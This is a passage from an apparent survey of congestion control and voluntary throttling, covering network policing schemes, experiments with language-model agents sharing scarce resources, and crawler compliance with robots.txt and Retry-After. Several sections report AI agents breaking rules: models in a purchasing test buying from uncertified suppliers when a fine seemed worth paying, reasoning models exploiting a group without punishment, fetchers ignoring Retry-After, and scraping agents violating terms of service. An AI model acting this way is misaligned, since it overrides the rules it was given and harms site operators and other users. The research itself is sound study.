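| Sends 200 megabits per second on one connection and never slows down | 69 or more | 10 | 10 |
| Opens 4 ordinary connections | 31 | 31 | 10 |
| Opens 40 ordinary connections | 82 | 82 | 10 |

Per-flow queueing removes the gain from ignoring losses, but not the gain from splitting traffic across more flows. Operators can configure Linux to group packets by address or customer instead. A customer who can use many addresses can get around grouping by address, but would need cheap extra subscriptions to get around grouping by customer. Grouping can also disadvantage honest users. An encrypted tunnel hides the flows inside it, so FQ-CoDel treats a whole office behind one tunnel as a single flow.

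Enforcement can also interfere with voluntary restraint. FQ-CoDel keeps delays so short that LEDBAT, which BitTorrent uses to yield to other traffic, no longer detects the delay that would make it slow down. Hoeiland-Joergensen and colleagues explain that LEDBAT then takes the same share of bandwidth as other flows.

### Limits on each subscriber

ISPs often enforce a customer's plan with a token bucket, a counter that fills at the permitted rate and empties as the customer sends data. Suppose a plan allows 50 megabits (6.25 megabytes) per second, with a reserve of 1 megabyte for bursts. A customer who starts sending 10 megabytes per second uses up the reserve in about a quarter of a second. After that, a policer drops the excess, which is 37.5 per cent of the packets, while a shaper queues it until the permitted rate allows it to be sent.

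These limits apply to the customer's whole connection to the ISP, so opening more flows doesn't help. A customer would have to pay for several lines to evade them, or spread the work over several rented servers, each with its own allowance. But a token bucket manages congestion crudely. It slows a customer down even when the network is empty at night, and it does nothing when many customers stay within their plans but together overload a link. In that case, a scheduler that divides the shared link between customers has to protect them from each other.

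The owner of a private network can go further. On Google's network between data centres, applications report how much bandwidth they need, and a central system called BwE allocates it. This works because one company controls every sender, which isn't the case on the public Internet.

### Floyd and Fall's penalty for unresponsive flows

Floyd and Fall wanted routers to identify flows that didn't respond to congestion and restrict them while the congestion lasted. They aimed to give senders an incentive to comply, since a flow that ignored losses would end up slower than one that backed off voluntarily.

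They proposed three tests that a router could run on a flow. The first compares the flow's rate with the square-root formula and flags it if it is too fast for TCP. The second checks whether the flow slowed down when losses increased. The third checks whether the flow took far more than its share of a congested link. To limit the work, the router could use its recently dropped packets to choose which flows to test, because the fastest flows lose the most packets.

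These tests are hard to apply fairly. The formula depends on the round-trip time, which the router doesn't know, and a flow may be reacting to losses on a different link. Modern algorithms such as CUBIC and BBR can also legitimately exceed the rate the formula gives, so Wang and colleagues needed a second test when they built their detector for Hysteria and TCP Brutal.

The tests also apply to each flow separately, so a customer who divides a transfer into forty ordinary connections passes every test, provided that each connection stays small and responds to losses. The IETF gives this weakness as the reason operators don't usually rely on per-flow limits for security, and adds that there has never been a universal need to police individual flows.

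### How re-ECN and ConEx would have charged senders for congestion

ISPs needed information that only the endpoints received to apply Briscoe's proposed cap on congestion volume. Re-ECN, which he and colleagues developed in the 2000s, would have made senders declare that information.

Under re-ECN, the receiver reports routers' congestion marks to the sender, as in ordinary ECN, and the sender then sets a separate signal on the same share of its next packets. The sender's ISP adds up the data carrying this signal and slows the customer down once the total exceeds an allowance. If routers mark 1 per cent of the packets on a path, a customer who sends 100 gigabytes over it would use 1 gigabyte of the allowance, while someone who sends the same amount over a path with no congestion would use none.

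A selfish sender would declare less congestion than it causes, so an auditor near the receiver compares the declarations with the routers' marks. If a sender declares 0.4 per cent and the marks show 1 per cent, the auditor drops packets until the sender gains nothing by under-declaring. Congestion Exposure (ConEx), the IETF's later version, works on the same principle and can also count lost packets.

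This scheme adds up the congestion declared on all of a customer's flows, so splitting traffic across more flows doesn't reduce the total. A cheat could still try to send short bursts on many new flows and abandon each before the auditor detected the cheating. ConEx guards against this by requiring senders to declare some congestion in advance.

Neither scheme came into general use, most likely because too many parties had to act before anyone benefited. Senders had to change their software, ISPs had to install policers and auditors, and networks needed new commercial terms, as Floyd and Allman had warned about Briscoe's ideas. Re-ECN also needed routers that mark packets, and as late as 2023 the IETF described such marking as only starting to appear. Customers had no reason to reveal the congestion they caused unless their ISP rewarded them for it, while ISPs could already sell plans with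 simple speed limits. The ECN nonce had failed for a similar reason.

### L4S and the dispute over policing

L4S is a newer service that offers very short delays, and it also depends on the sender's behaviour. Classic senders such as CUBIC need a fairly long queue to keep a link busy after they cut their windows. An L4S sender receives marks as soon as a short queue forms and makes small, frequent adjustments, so the queue can stay at about a millisecond. Routers that support L4S keep a separate queue for each kind of traffic. When classic traffic builds up, the router marks more L4S packets, which makes L4S senders leave room for it.

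The sender chooses the queue by setting a value in the packet header, which became free when the IETF retired the nonce. Comcast uses this value to sort traffic into its low-delay queue (Comcast, 2024). Singh and colleagues report that T-Mobile has also deployed L4S and that Apple's FaceTime and NVIDIA's game-streaming service support it.

L4S requires senders to reduce their rate during congestion, as before, and also to avoid sudden bursts that would delay everyone else in the short queue. Its designers expect self-interest to help, because an application that sends in bursts delays its own packets most. Marking a large CUBIC download as L4S also gains nothing, since CUBIC needs the longer queue. These incentives should deter casual abuse, but not a sender that ignores congestion and can tolerate losing packets.

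In *Related to "Non-L4S traffic abusing the L-queue" discussion during the interim*, a 2022 thread on an IETF mailing list, participants discussed a sender that puts 40 megabits per second into a 50-megabit link and never slows down. Briscoe, who had become one of L4S's designers, replied that policing was optional for operators and that most of the Internet worked fine without it. His colleague Koen De Schepper cited tests in which the double queue divided capacity much as an ordinary single queue would. A critic objected that the double queue exists because L4S and classic traffic cannot safely mix, so it has failed at its purpose if an unresponsive sender makes it behave like a single queue. Briscoe and De Schepper had shown that L4S need not make matters worse than before, but not that it could keep delays short when senders do not slow down.

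Cable networks have since adopted a method that can score each flow by its part in causing the queue, which Briscoe and White describe in *The DOCSIS Queue Protection Algorithm to Preserve Low Latency* (2026). Each arriving packet adds its size multiplied by the current probability of marking to its flow's score, and the score falls at a constant rate of about 4 megabits per second. A flow sending at 40 megabits per second adds 2 megabits per second to its score when the probability is 5 per cent, so the score does not build up. At 20 per cent it adds 8 megabits per second, and the score climbs. Once the delay passes a threshold, the equipment moves packets from high-scoring flows into the classic queue. The score measures congestion as Briscoe proposed in 2007, but for each flow rather than each customer, so a sender that splits its traffic over ten flows gets ten allowances. The equipment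 keeps separate records for only 32 flows, which limits how far splitting can go but may also put unrelated flows under one score.

L4S senders can also cause or suffer harm at routers that lack the double queue. According to Singh and colleagues, L4S senders can dominate classic flows if both share a single queue that marks packets. Under the rules, L4S senders are supposed to adapt in that case, but they can't reliably detect it. In an ordinary queue that only drops packets, L4S senders are at a disadvantage instead. When Singh and colleagues added such a bottleneck upstream, an L4S flow fell from 54 megabits per second to between 10 and 28, depending on where the bottleneck was. The rules require L4S senders to be no more aggressive than Reno after a loss, so a developer would have a selfish reason to ignore the rules just where classic traffic needs protection.

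Singh and colleagues suggest giving L4S traffic priority at such routers, up to a fixed cap. The cap applies to all L4S traffic together, so senders cannot raise the total by splitting their flows. But the cap doesn't stop one L4S sender from taking capacity from another.

### Conditions under which compliance held

Several conditions held at the same time while voluntary throttling worked. No one has observed the Internet without them, so the record cannot show which were essential:

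- **Few people chose the throttle.** Operating-system developers and a few large companies made the decision for nearly everyone else.
- **Changing it took effort.** Users needed skill or special software, and most would have gained too little to bother.
- **The companies that could change it had something to lose.** They relied on the same links for their own customers, and outsiders could identify and criticise them.
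- **Compliance often helped the sender.** Jacobson's repairs made transfers faster for those who installed them, and LEDBAT protected its user's own household.
- **Most senders wanted a limited amount.** Short transfers and video streams stopped asking for more long before they filled a typical link.
- **Shared links usually had room to spare.** ISPs could add capacity before demand overtook it.
- **Customers had some protection from each other.** Where ISPs divided capacity between customers, a defector mainly hurt other users of the same connection.
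- **New customer identities cost money.** Anyone could open forty connections, but forty subscriptions were expensive.
- **Defectors still backed off somewhat.** Most senders that broke a rule sent too much at the start or recovered too quickly, but slowed down when congestion became severe.

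## Experiments with AI agents that share limited capacity

Researchers have given groups of language-model agents control of small shared resources, such as servers, roads and fish stocks. The groups often performed badly, either because agents crowded one option when each would have done better by choosing another (a coordination failure), or because each agent gained by taking more and leaving less for the others (defection). The two problems need different throttles, because uncoordinated agents need a way to act differently from each other, while defectors need a reason to hold back. Most of the experiments show coordination failures.

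### Sixteen agents and two servers

In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two simulated servers. Server A could process six jobs per round and server B could process two. In each round, an agent could send its job to A, send it to B or wait. If a server received too many requests, a lottery decided which ones it accepted, and the other agents had to try again. Jobs expired after four rounds. The agents could not communicate, and each had instructions to finish its own job.

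In a control test with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, both servers worked throughout, and every agent saw how many requests each server had received, completed and rejected in the previous round. All 12 groups followed the same sequence.

| Round | Agents left | Where they went | Jobs completed | Places unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | All to A | 6 | 2 at B |
| 2 | 10 | All to B | 2 | 6 at A |
| 3 | 8 | All to A | 6 | 2 at B |

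The last two jobs went through in round 4. A perfect split would have finished all 16 in two rounds. Groups that did not see the counts finished sooner, because their rejected agents mostly tried A again instead of all moving to B.

In the main experiment, A was down for two rounds and then recovered, but the status report was two rounds out of date, so it still listed A as down. TCP senders keep probing for spare capacity, but the agents did not do this unprompted. In a test that began with two rounds at B, neither Luna nor Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 tried A in any of 1,152 decisions. After a 69-word explanation that A might recover, 58 per cent of Luna agents and 99 per cent of Haiku agents tried it when the status report had an expanded layout, but at most 1.4 per cent did when a compact layout gave the same capacities.

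Ezaki and colleagues then tested whether a group could make full use of good news. Nine agents remained, with one round to go, and all of them received a true record that A had just completed a job. If *m* agents choose A and *b* choose B, the group completes:

- jobs = min(*m*, 6) + min(*b*, 2)

Seven agents at A and two at B complete eight jobs, while nine at A complete only six. Agents with identical information have the same probability of choosing A, so they can split between the servers only by chance. They complete the most jobs on average, 7.40, when each chooses A about 74 per cent of the time. None of the five models tested reached that figure. Luna, Haiku, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly every request to A and completed about six jobs. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured the smaller server and completed 4.9. All five models also fell short of 7.40 without the news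 that A was working, so the news did not create the problem. Sol completed only 2.1 jobs before it received the news.

No agent gained from this crowding. When eight others choose A, a ninth agent has a two in three chance of succeeding there but would be certain to succeed at B. Telling Luna and Haiku how many agents remained did not reduce the crowding on average.

Giving the agents different information helped two of the models. The researchers added a random number between 0 and 1 to each prompt without explaining its purpose. In one version, all nine agents in a group got the same number, and in the other, each got a different one. Both versions used the same set of prompts and differed only in how they grouped them. The table shows the average number of jobs completed, out of a possible eight.

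| Model | No number | Same number for the group | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sol sent A 160 of 216 requests in one version with numbers and 158 in the other, but the requests were spread more evenly across the groups when the numbers were different. Haiku ignored the numbers until the instructions included a rule for using them. When the rule sent agents with numbers below 0.22 to B and all others to A, Haiku and Sol followed it exactly and completed 7.46 jobs. In another test, Opus refused to answer a third of the prompts that contained a number.

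Crowding does no damage when there is enough capacity or time. With six agents left instead of nine, or with a second round remaining, Haiku still sent every request to A and lost no jobs. The models' choices also varied between test dates. With identical prompts, the share of Luna agents that chose A without the good news ranged from 27 to 52 per cent.

### Random delays in retry rules

Ezaki and colleagues compare their remedy to jitter, a random delay that engineers add to retry rules. *ContinuityBench* (2026) describes what can happen without it. When a language model provider failed, 100 requests moved at once to a backup provider with a strict limit, for example 15 requests per minute. The backup rejected most of them, and the program waited exactly two seconds before sending them again. The rejected requests all came back together, at a rate of almost 3,000 per minute, so the limit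 never had time to reset. Random delays spread the requests out enough for the limit to reset.

Clients that fail together also lengthen their waits together, so waiting longer after each failure does not by itself stop them from retrying at the same time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore recommends waits that grow and include a random component, and a limit on the fraction of traffic that retries may take up.

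In a retry rule, ordinary code draws a random number and applies it. A language model may ignore a random number it is given, and if it has none, it may base its choice on something else in the prompt. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026), the same three researchers had agents in groups of four decide separately whether to take part in an activity. The aim was for a third of the group to take part. Each prompt contained an identifier, a very long number used as a label. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash usually took part if the identifier was in the lowest third of the possible range.

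With private random identifiers, this worked about as well as independent random choice. When all four agents shared an identifier, all four made the same choice in about 90 per cent of groups, compared with about 20 per cent for independent choices. Agents still took part about a third of the time on average, so testing one agent at a time would not have revealed the problem. Even with a prompt to choose at random and independently of each other, 61 per cent of Sol groups and 69 per cent of Gemini groups were unanimous.

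Different identifiers could fail too. One common format begins with the time of creation, so identifiers made in the same millisecond were all in the lowest third, and about 94 per cent of agents took part. A developer who relies on agents to spread out their own requests would have to check which part of the prompt the agents use for randomness. Letting code draw the random number and apply the delay is safer.

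### A warning that everyone receives

A shared message can also synchronize agents' choices. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), Ezaki's team had 50 agents running GPT-5.4 mini choose between two identical roads in each round. Travel time on each road was 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the fraction of agents on it, so an even split took everyone 60 minutes. When a message named the road that had been less crowded in the previous round, the average travel time was 64 minutes.

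The researchers then added one sentence warning that many drivers would probably see the same message and switch. About 96 per cent of agents ended up on the same road, most of them stayed there, and the average travel time rose to 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, any of the 47 could have cut its own time from 95 to 26 minutes by switching. The pattern was still there after 100 rounds.

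Twelve groups of 20 people, half of which received the warning, averaged about 62 minutes. Some people habitually followed the message and others habitually did the opposite, which may have kept the roads balanced. In mixed groups, people learned to take the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents and five people, the people averaged 44 minutes and the agents averaged 80.

The size of the effect depended on the model. The warning added only three to five minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, while GPT-6 Luna with its default reasoning crowded one road even without the warning. All the prompts told agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to outguess each other. The format of a message can also matter. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026), GPT agents synchronized when they read numerical summaries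 of the others' positions but not when they read histograms, while Claude agents did the reverse in one setting.

These results suggest a weakness in any throttle that sends the same notice to every agent. A status page that tells every agent the same server is overloaded could lead them to crowd onto another one, whereas packet loss reaches only some TCP senders at a time.

### More elaborate agents under scarcity

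Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied seven agents competing for a resource that could serve between one and six of them. The agents used small models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with 124 to 410 million parameters. In each round, a model read a list of how many agents had recently tried to use the resource and predicted the next number. It did not know the capacity. Outside code, which did, added up the probabilities the model gave to every number the resource could serve. If that total is *f*, the agent tried to use the resource with probability:

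- chance of trying = *p* × *f* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*)

The agent follows its model's forecast when the setting *p* is near 1 and does the opposite when *p* is near 0. If the model forecasts a 60 per cent chance that demand will fit within capacity, the agent tries 60 per cent of the time with *p* at 1 and 40 per cent of the time with *p* at 0.

Johnson compared five levels of sophistication, which combined different models, values of *p* that changed with experience, and a tendency to form groups with similar agents. When capacity was below about half the number of agents, the simplest level caused the least overload. At a capacity of one, the most elaborate level overloaded the resource in 91.5 per cent of rounds, while agents that each chose independently to use it with a one in seven chance would do so in about 26 per cent. When capacity was well above half the number of agents, the two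 most elaborate levels almost never caused an overload. With 11 and 15 agents, the point at which sophistication began to reduce overload was also about half the number of agents.

Under scarcity, results were worst at the second level, where identical models adjusted *p* from experience and could all move together. Overload did not rise steadily with each addition. At a capacity of two, forming groups reduced it by 11.9 percentage points because it broke up larger herds.

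The language model only predicted demand, while outside code decided whether each agent tried to use the resource, adjusted *p* and formed the groups, so "Intelligence" in the title is misleading. At the simplest level, every agent tried with a probability equal to capacity divided by population, so the right probability was built in. The experiment is good evidence that correlated choices are most dangerous when capacity is scarce, but it provides little evidence about what a capable agent would decide for itself.

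In a companion study, *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), the models made the decisions themselves. Agents in groups of three or four were told the capacity and the number of players, and in each round chose whether to request a unit of the resource. An agent scored a point for requesting when there was room or for staying away when there was not, and otherwise lost a point. With four agents and a capacity of two, larger models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5 per cent of rounds, and smaller ones in 53.8 per cent. If each agent had decided by flipping a coin, the rate would have been 31.25 per cent.

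The comparison between large and small models is weak, because the runs also differed in the personalities that the prompts assigned and in how the researchers added randomness. Personality had a large effect, as three cautious agents sharing a capacity of one caused an overload in 25 per cent of rounds, while three optimists did so in 89 per cent. Requesting too often also hurt the agents that did it, and three of them requested a unit in every round and never got one. Newer models surpassed those in this study long ago, but Sol and Opus, both using reasoning, crowded one server in the experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, so better reasoning hasn't removed the problem.

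### Bidding for network capacity

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tested Google's Gemini Pro in a game based on Kelly's model of a network. Agents bid for a link, each gets a share proportional to its bid, and each pays what it bid. Unlike the price-takers in Kelly's analysis, these agents could take account of how their own bids changed the price. If *V* is the value of the whole link to an agent, its net gain is:

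- gain = *V* × own bid / (sum of all bids) − own bid

Suppose two agents each value the link at 2. At the Nash equilibrium, each bids 0.5, gets half the link and gains 0.5. If each bids 0.1 instead, each still gets half the link but gains 0.9.

When the agents were instructed to maximise only their gain in the current round, they settled at the equilibrium. When they were told that lower bids would benefit both of them, and were advised to match a cooperative opponent and punish a greedy one, they moved close to the best joint outcome. This is weak evidence of spontaneous cooperation, since the prompt largely supplied the strategy. The agents also saved money without giving up any capacity, so they behaved more like buyers who agree to keep prices down than like senders that reduce their rate.

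The second game in the study resembles a shared link more closely than the first. Each agent chose a quantity, and every unit cost more as the total rose. Two agents began at the equilibrium of 5 units each. In the second round, one cut its quantity to 4. The other later followed, and by the fifth round both had reached 3.75, the best joint outcome. When the researchers made one agent take more, the other retaliated, then cooperated again after the first backed down. Cooperation broke down near the end, and in the last round an agent chose whatever was best for itself.

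This fits the theory of repeated games, but it depended on the agents seeing each other's choices. When several agents played and saw only the total of those choices, they behaved erratically and did not reach the cooperative outcome, and a TCP sender sees even less than the total.

In *CCA Reimagined* (2026), a language model itself set a sender's congestion window. The resulting flows shared capacity fairly with each other but got less of it than flows using conventional algorithms that raised their windows more aggressively.

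### Taking too much from a common resource

Experiments in which agents gain from overuse come closer to testing defection. A well-known early one is GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues published in 2024. A group of agents, typically five, shares a lake that holds up to 100 units of fish. According to the rules in *Theory of Scene* (2026), each agent states how much it will catch, the remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100, and the stock collapses if it falls below 5. The game lasts up to 12 rounds.

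If each of five agents takes 10 units, 50 remain and the lake refills by the next round. If one agent takes 20 each round instead, the stock falls to 80 and then to 40, and the third round's catch empties the lake. The greedy agent gains 20 extra units over two rounds, but then loses most of its future catch, as do the others. According to the summary in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of 2024 models sustained the resource, mostly because the others failed to think through the long-term effects of their catch.

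Newer models still have this weakness under scarcity. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four agents running GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.3 shared an energy reserve. The agents needed a combined 11 kilowatt-hours from it per round. The researchers varied how fast the reserve could refill. They told each agent to maintain its own supply and mentioned that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity.

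All three models preserved the reserve when it could refill by 11 kilowatt-hours or more per round. When it could refill by at most 9.17, their requests averaged 1.21 times that amount, and within five to seven rounds the reserve fell below the level at which it refilled fastest. They could have avoided this by switching off some of their own demand.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated that purely selfish agents would drain the reserve only if they gave too little weight to the future. The language models therefore reduced their own later supply as well as the other agents'. In GovSim too, an agent that overfishes soon harms itself, so neither experiment shows a stable gain from defection. A sender that ignores packet loss may get such a gain, because the link recovers as soon as traffic falls.

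*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) gives evidence that agents do not defect by default. In its game, a group is worse off unless its members contribute enough, and each member gives up something by contributing. The researchers paired language models with scripted partners whose behaviour made every contribution a pure loss. No model stopped contributing altogether, and two kept contributing even after the outcome was certain. This tendency could help a voluntary throttle work, but it would also make the agents easy to exploit.

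Competition between users could still favour selfish agents. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) begins with the example of many assistants sharing a rate-limited online service. The researchers had three models write strategies as computer code, with instructions to be either selfish or collective, and then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the choices of more successful users. In the common-resource game, an agent could take a small share of the remaining stock or twice as much, and a full stock ran out if everyone took the larger share. In the public-goods game, a contribution produced a net gain for the group but not for the contributor. In the collective-risk game, the group needed contributions from at least half its members. The table shows the share of users who ended up with collective agents and the group's total gain,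 scaled from 0 (the worst possible result) to 100 (the best).

| Game | Collective agents, groups of 4 | Gain, groups of 4 | Collective agents, groups of 64 | Gain, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common resource | 56% | 91 | 19% | 15 |
| Public goods | 40% | 65 | 11% | 4 |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57 | 9% | 23 |

Small groups sometimes consisted entirely of collective agents, which did well enough for others to copy them. In large groups this almost never happened, and selfish agents took over. A busy Internet link is more like the large group, with many anonymous senders. But the simulated agents were selfish because their users had told them to be, and the users' choices drove the change. Willis and colleagues also left out the cost of switching, which Christin and colleagues had used to explain why people did not change TCP. The result is therefore a warning about what could happen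 if users can easily see which agents perform best and copy them.

Agents have had mixed success at enforcing restraint among themselves. In a version of GovSim described in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents wrote rules as short programs and voted on them. They proposed rules that would have saved the group, including some that removed members, but voted those rules down. *PAVE* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which agents chose between a group that punished free-riders and one that did not. Models trained for reasoning chose the group without punishment and exploited it, while GPT-4o joined the group with punishment and cooperated. The reasoning models came closer to deliberate defection than most agents in these experiments.

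### Rules that an agent could ignore

No published experiment seems to have given agents a back-off rule, let them ignore it and measured both their gain and the harm to others. The nearest test of retry behaviour, *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), examines what an agent does when a request to a tool times out. The first request may have succeeded, in which case a second could make the same change twice. A special key can prevent this by letting the tool recognise the repeat. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the right key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called an extra, unnecessary key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". *RetryBench* did not test whether agents retry too often on a crowded service, but its results show that small changes in wording can change how an agent retries.

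There is better evidence on whether agents obey a different kind of costly rule. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. The researchers told the models to keep costs down and informed them that state regulation required certified suppliers for purchases over 1,000 dollars. The cheapest certified supplier charged 5,200 dollars, and the cheapest overall charged 2,800. Across all conditions, the models chose a certified supplier between 43.5 and 89.5 per cent of the time.

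With a plain command and no mention of penalties, ten of the twelve models complied every time. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was 2,400 dollars, five of those ten still complied every time, but compliance fell from 100 to 34 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100 to 48 per cent for Gemma 4. Those two models seem to have treated the fine as worth paying. Pressure from managers and users also led to many violations. In 96 per cent of violations, the model's stated reasoning mentioned the rule. Breaking it anyway to save the user money is much closer to defection than crowding the wrong server is.

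An agent that follows a back-off rule also puts its user at a disadvantage, usually a delay, for the benefit of others. If agents treat such rules the same way, a weak penalty for ignoring them could be worse than none. But a web server's request lacks the authority of a state regulation, and a short wait is a much smaller burden than a cost of 2,400 dollars, so agents could comply more or less often. Some developers don't rely on the model to back off. *HiveMind* (2026) places an AIMD controller between the agents and the service they use.

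## Automated clients that are told to slow down

Website operators can ask clients to slow down more explicitly than routers can. A plain router only drops a packet, while a web server can return a "too many requests" code, specify how many seconds to wait, or publish a minimum gap between requests in advance. Automated clients follow these requests unevenly, and much of what looks like compliance has other causes.

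### Status codes, waiting times and robots.txt

A web server includes a three-digit status code in every response. Code 429 means that the client has sent too many requests, and 503 means that the server can't handle the request for now, perhaps because it is overloaded. The server can send a Retry-After header with either code, giving a number of seconds to wait or a time to try again. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, note that a client may retry after such failures but that no standard obliges it to wait for the time given.

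If the server gives no waiting time, a careful client uses exponential back-off, which means doubling its wait after each failure and adding a random delay. *HiveMind* uses a typical formula, with retries numbered from zero and a maximum wait:

- wait before retry *k* = base × 2ᵏ + a random time between 0 and the base

With a base of one second, the client waits between 1 and 2 seconds, then between 2 and 3, then between 4 and 5. In TCP, the operating system doubles the wait for every program, but on the web each client's developer has to add this behavior.

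The third request to slow down comes before any overload. A site's robots.txt file lists which automated clients may read which pages, and many sites add a line such as "Crawl-delay: 30", which asks for at least 30 seconds between requests. This line is not part of the official protocol, and even the official rules "are not a form of access authorization", according to the standard as quoted in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026). The paper also describes how crawlers should treat errors when they request robots.txt itself. A crawler that receives a 503 should treat the whole site as off limits, but one that receives a 429 should treat the site as having no restrictions, so a server that uses a 429 to limit requests for the file removes its own rules.

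| Signal | Who sends it | Who sees it | What happens if the client ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost packet | A router with a full queue | The sender's operating system, about a round trip later | The data is still missing, and resending it may cause more losses |
| 429 or 503 | The server, or equipment in front of it | The program that made the request | The client still has no page, and the server has to answer each new attempt |
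| Retry-After | The same server | The same program, if it reads the header | An early retry may succeed or fail again |
| Crawl-delay | The site's owner, in advance | Only clients that read robots.txt | The client gets its pages sooner, unless the site blocks it |

A 429 response is more selective than a lost packet, because a server can count requests by address or account and refuse only the heaviest users. It therefore enforces a limit as well as signaling clients to slow down, although a client can stay below a per-address limit by using many addresses.

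Crawl-delay is the weakest of these signals, because a client that ignores it faces no automatic penalty. It also doesn't adjust to the server's current load, so a 30-second delay stays the same whether the server is quiet or about to fail.

### The Duke University experiment

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested crawl-delay on one busy website at Duke University. They used four versions of robots.txt for two weeks each. The first restricted almost nothing, the second set a crawl-delay of 30 seconds between requests for all bots, the third allowed most bots into only one part of the site, and the fourth banned most bots from every page. Eight bots, most of them from search engines, were exempt from the last two versions.

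A bot's score for the delay was the share of gaps between its requests that lasted at least 30 seconds. Its score for the ban was the share of its requests that went to robots.txt, which bots may always read. The average score was 0.62 for the delay and 0.26 for the ban.

| Type of bot | 30-second delay | Full ban |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| AI search crawlers | 0.90 | 0.35 |
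| Search engine crawlers | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| AI data scrapers | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Headless browsers | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Data scrapers collect text for training AI models. Headless browsers run without a visible window, and scrapers often use them.

Kim and colleagues concluded that bots are less likely to obey stricter rules. The average scores are weak evidence for this, because a bot can comply with the delay by accident. A bot that reads one page a minute and never opens robots.txt scores 1 for complying with the delay and 0 for complying with the ban, without changing its behaviour.

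A better test is whether a bot slowed down when the delay took effect. By this measure, only six of 27 bots improved significantly. One of the six, BrightEdge's crawler, never opened robots.txt during the delay test, so it probably slowed down for some other reason. Two others, Python-requests and Go-http-client, are programming tools that many unrelated people use, so a different mix of users could have changed their scores. The clearest cases are GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, and the crawlers of Semantic Scholar and DataForSEO. Even GPTBot waited the full 30 seconds between requests only 63 per cent of the time.

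The high score for AI assistants, 0.91, comes from a single bot, ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when people ask ChatGPT about them. Its score was significantly lower during the delay test than before it, so the 0.91 mostly reflects how far apart in time people's questions were. The score for headless browsers also comes from a single name, HeadlessChrome, and it fell too.

In the delay test, 9 of the 34 bots never read robots.txt. Others may have read it too rarely to notice a change within two weeks. On three other sites, fewer than 40 per cent of AI assistants and AI search crawlers consistently checked the file at least once a week.

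The scoring also favours clients that spread their requests across addresses. Kim and colleagues measured gaps separately for each combination of network, address and bot name, and counted a combination with a single visit as fully compliant. A scraper that sent a thousand requests at once from a thousand addresses would score a perfect 1. Bots can also give a false name, so impostors may be responsible for some of the bad behaviour. The four versions ran one after another on the same site, so an ordinary change in a crawler's workload could look like a response to the rules.

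### AI search agents and the ten-second wait

Between September and November 2026, Chen and colleagues tested AI services that fetch web pages to answer users' questions. They put new pages on two of their own sites, asked each service about a page, and had the server refuse the request with a ten-second Retry-After. The table shows how many requests reached the server for each question.

| Service | After a 503 | After a 429 |
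|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3–4 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 |
| xAI | 5–7 | 5–7 |

No service waited ten seconds and then tried again. Some gave up after one refusal, which causes less load than waiting and returning, so Chen and colleagues are too harsh in concluding that every service ignored Retry-After. OpenAI's fetcher violated the header most clearly, by retrying after a 503 before the ten seconds had passed. The result for xAI is harder to interpret because its fetcher typically sends six overlapping requests per question even when nothing is wrong. The researchers also couldn't confirm that the header reached each company's own software, although it did reach an ordinary outside client.

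Per-address limits would have little effect on xAI's fetcher because its 8,286 requests came from 7,774 addresses on about 1,260 networks. The requests also carried the names of ordinary browsers. The scoring method used at Duke would count most of those addresses as fully compliant.

These services also reduce the load on websites in ways the sites don't request. All three reused a page fetched for one customer to answer another customer's question. They also delayed retrying some pages after a failure. After a 503, Anthropic's service did not request the same page again for up to about 11 hours, even though the page was working, and OpenAI's service waited about 25 minutes. These delays reduce traffic to a failing server, but they also keep the page out of answers after the server recovers. The tests followed individual pages, so they don't show whether a service would slow down across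 a whole site if thousands of its users asked about different pages.

Only Anthropic's fetcher read robots.txt. According to OpenAI's documentation, the rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because a person starts each request. In the Duke experiment, ChatGPT-User had requested only robots.txt while the full ban was in force. One company's decision can therefore change how a large amount of traffic behaves, much as Google's choice of algorithm does for TCP.

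An agent that reads the rules may still break them. *ScrapeBench* (2026) gives AI agents scraping tasks and checks whether they comply with each website's robots.txt and terms of service. One GPT agent opened robots.txt every time and the terms 83 per cent of the time, but complied in 14 per cent of cases. Most violations came from misreading the terms, typically because an agent found that robots.txt allowed scraping and disregarded the rest. The tasks concerned permission to scrape rather than speed, but they show that counting how many agents open a rules file can greatly overstate how many obey it.

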